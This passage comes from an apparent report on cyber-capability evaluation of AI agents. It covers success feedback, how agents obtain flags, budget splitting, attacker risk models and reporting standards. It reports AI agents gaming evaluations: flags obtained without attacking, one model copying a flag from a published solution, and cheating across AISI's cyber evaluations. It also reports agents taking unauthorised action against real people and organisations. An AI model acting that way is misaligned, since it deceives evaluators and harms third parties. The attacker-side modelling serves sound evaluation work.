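A misuser who can test candidate exploits also learns which ones failed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper mostly by AISI researchers, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this kind of feedback helps outside cybersecurity. They ran six models on five benchmarks and let each model submit answers repeatedly within a run. In one condition, the model received a score for each answer, which on most of the benchmarks was either right or wrong. In the other, it received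 only confirmation that its answer was saved.

The table shows how many percentage points the success rate gained between the first submission and the last.

| Benchmark | Tools available to the agent | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Significant effect of feedback on success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | None | 9.3 | 25.2 | Yes |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Command line and Python | 12.7 | 16.0 | Yes |
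| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Command line and Python | 8.4 | 12.4 | No |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | Command line and Python | 5.3 | 7.5 | No |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | None | 12.7 | 15.7 | No |

The difference between Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench may arise because TerminalBench agents could already test their own work by running commands and seeing what happened, so outside feedback may have added little. McFadyen and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the other benchmarks only partly support it. Agents on SWE-Bench Pro had the same tools and still benefited somewhat from feedback. Models on HealthBench had no tools, but feedback made no significant difference there either.

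Feedback seemed to save time on TerminalBench. Agents with feedback made 90% of their eventual gain within five submissions, while agents without it needed fourteen.

The condition without feedback is also a poor model of someone who has no oracle. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, which assumes that someone can pick out the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. The 9.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam therefore probably overstates the benefit for a person who receives a dozen answers and can't check them.

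The largest gap in this evidence is that the paper's cyber results, from 71 hacking challenges and the imitation company network, all come from runs with success feedback. On the challenges, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit. This shows that models with such feedback can benefit from very large budgets, but not how much worse they would do without it. We can't estimate that difference from the results on exam questions or command-line tasks, because they differ so much from each other.

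The challenges also give agents two advantages that a real attacker may lack. Agents know that the target can be exploited, because it contains a flag, the planted secret they must submit, and they know to stop when a submission is correct. Someone attacking the address-book program would have to set up a copy, plant a secret in it and write a test, and that version of the program might have no flaw.

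That takes little effort for widely used software, but it may be the hardest part of attacking a private web application, whose access rules only the owner knows.

An evaluator could measure the value of an oracle by running the same cyber tasks under three conditions:

- The agent can run candidates and receives a verdict on each submission.
- The agent can run candidates but receives no verdict, and must choose one to submit.
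- The agent can read the code but can't run anything, and must choose one to submit.

If agents did almost as well without verdicts as with them, they could presumably build their own tests, and a misuser wouldn't need much skill to supply one. A large drop in performance would mean that the agents' success had partly depended on the benchmark's flag.

### How agents obtain the flag

A correct flag doesn't always show that an agent attacked anything. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 public challenges. The agents found 1,056 flags:

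| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag by reasoning, which people then verified | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

When Milner and colleagues counted only the flags that came from attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%, and the ranking of the models changed considerably.

Most of the unsupported flags were exposed somewhere the agent could read them. This happened 151 times, compared with 17 cases in which the agent remembered the flag or looked it up. In one of those 17, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target and instead copied the flag from the organisers' published solution on GitHub.

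A correct flag is a weak test of whether an attack took place. Excluding 47 runs that couldn't be assessed, there were about 500 attempts that neither carried out an attack nor worked out the flag by reasoning. About 170 of them still produced the right flag, which implies a false accept rate of roughly 34%.

More attempts don't average out this error, because it depends partly on the challenge. On 13% of the challenges that at least one model solved, no model got the flag by carrying out an attack. An evaluator who ran one of these challenges a hundred times might report that a model exploits it very reliably, even though the model never carried out an attack.

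An attacker wouldn't care how they obtained a real password. But a flag left in a challenge's files or printed in a published solution usually has no equivalent on a real target, so counting it inflates the risk estimate.

Milner and colleagues tried to find these cases with a simple detector that looked at the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags that came from attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones as suspicious, so it was practically useless. Their full method uses language models to label every step of a run. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 runs agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack had taken place and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had come from the target without one.

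The problem extends beyond public challenges. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cutting off the internet would prevent agents from looking up solutions. A stronger reason to restrict access is that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in AISI's July 2026 tests with open internet access.

### One long attempt or many short ones

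An evaluator with 50 million tokens can use them on one long attempt or on ten attempts of 5 million each. The agent can learn from its mistakes during a long attempt, but starting over lets it escape a bad plan.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones on their five non-cyber benchmarks, dividing the same total budget equally among the ten. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded, so the results apply to somebody who can recognise a success.

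| Benchmark | Total tokens per task | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Short attempts did better on average than longer ones on every benchmark. On the three benchmarks where agents work with tools over many steps, as they do when writing exploits, the advantage was small and appeared only near the maximum budget. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the tokens across attempts began to help somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens, presumably because at smaller budgets the shorter runs ended before the agent had got far enough.

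Newer models generally gained less from splitting one long attempt into several short ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short attempts than with one long one. If this pattern holds in cyber tasks, evaluations that give a model many brief attempts will increasingly understate what it can do.

The best choice may lie between one long session and many independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on numerically scored programming and research tasks, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. It compared each agent's progress with the best of several independent attempts. In theory, the best of ten independent attempts beats a single new one about 91% of the time, because any of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Agents often improved faster than independent attempts would at first, as they built on their earlier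 work, but later fell behind.

Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three sessions on a shape-packing puzzle, based on when the agent's progress had slowed. By their ratings, this split would beat one long session about 82% of the time and ten short ones about 89% of the time. They tested a single puzzle, in which every partial solution received a score. An agent developing an exploit usually gets much less information about whether it is getting closer, so the best split for exploits may be quite different.

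Success also depends on what the agent can test during each attempt. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) compared two ways for Claude Sonnet 4 to use the same token budget on 15 hard coding tasks. The model solved all 15 when it could use test results to revise its program, but levelled off at 13 (86.7%) when it wrote independent programs and the best was chosen using a perfect test. The difference is only two tasks, and the model is old, but the finding fits the earlier results on guided attempts.

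A cyber evaluator should therefore try several splits of the same total budget and report the best one for each type of task, since an attacker can do the same. Some of this takes little extra compute, because the evaluator can use five runs of 50 million tokens to estimate what five runs of 10 million would have achieved, apart from METR's concern about planning.

### The same model against two targets

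Even a good success curve isn't enough to determine the risk, because the number of useful attempts depends on the target. An evaluation might find that a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, at $10 each, and that a newer model succeeds in 10%.

The first target runs standard software that anyone can copy. An attacker makes up to 200 attempts on a replica, with an oracle that accepts every working exploit and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others. The attacker uses the first accepted exploit on the real system, where an exploit that works on the replica has an 80% chance of working too.

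With the older model, about 95% of the accepted exploits work, and the attacker has a 98.6% chance of getting one accepted within 200 attempts. The chance of breaking into the real system is therefore

0.80 × 0.953 × 0.986 ≈ 75%

The attacker needs about 47 attempts on average, which cost $470.

The second target is a private system that the attacker can't copy. Every attempt takes place on the live system, and defenders detect 20% of the failures and shut the attacker out. By the formula for live attempts, the chance of success with the older model is

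0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.20) ≈ 9%

The same calculations for the newer model complete the table.

| Model | Success per attempt | Chance against the copyable target | Chance against the monitored target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Newer | 10% | 79% | 36% |

The newer model adds little danger for the copyable target, since the attacker could already make enough attempts to succeed. The chance of success is now close to the 80% ceiling set by transfer, although the average cost falls from $470 to about $99. The newer model is about four times as dangerous as the older one for the monitored target.

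The older model would score 2% on the first attempt and 98% within 200 attempts, while the newer one would score 10% and almost 100%. An evaluator who reported only the 200-attempt scores might conclude that nothing important had changed. With only the first-attempt scores, the evaluator might overlook that the older model was already a serious threat to anything an attacker could copy.

The estimate for the monitored target is probably too high, because a single attempt can include dozens of commands, any of which might raise an alarm. A lockout after five failures would also lower the older model's chance from 9% to about 6.5%.

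But an attacker who manages to rehearse on a copy of the important part would be back at 75% if the exploit transfers equally well.

### What an evaluation report should state

Readers often can't tell which limits applied when a published score was measured. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, including developers' reports, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 93% omitted the cost limit, and 46% omitted the number of submissions per run.

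*CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, describes how OpenAI reported the GPT-5 series' results on hacking challenges. OpenAI estimated the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, based on 16 runs, but left out the token and turn limits for each task. A model that solves a challenge in 10% of attempts would score 72% by this measure. That is a reasonable way to estimate the risk from someone who can test 12 candidates, but readers can't fairly compare it with another model's score from a single attempt.

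For exploit generation, five items would let readers adapt a result to the attacker and target they are worried about:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Success against budget | The success rate at several token and dollar budgets, the number of runs behind each, and how the evaluator split the budget |
| Source of the oracle | Whether the evaluator supplied the test or the agent built it, and what the agent learned after each failure |
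| False accept rate | The share of non-working candidates that passed, how the evaluator measured it, and whether a pass required the intended attack |
| Replica access | Whether the agent had a copy of the target, its source code or administrator access, and how closely the copy matched a real system |
| Limit on live attempts | How many failures the test allowed on the target itself, and which actions would have raised an alarm |

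The success curve and the replica details matter most for targets an attacker can copy. For a monitored system, the most useful figures are the success rate on the first live attempt and the number of alarms triggered during the attack. If a report gives only one score, readers have to guess which situation it describes.

The false accept rate needs its own error bars, because its effect grows with the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, used a language model to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, then checked its verdicts against two stronger models. The grader had wrongly accepted one of 2,186 incorrect answers, a rate of 0.05%, though the true rate could be as high as 0.26%. At that higher rate, the chance of at least one false success on a question the tested model can't answer would be less than 3% over ten attempts and about 23% over a hundred.
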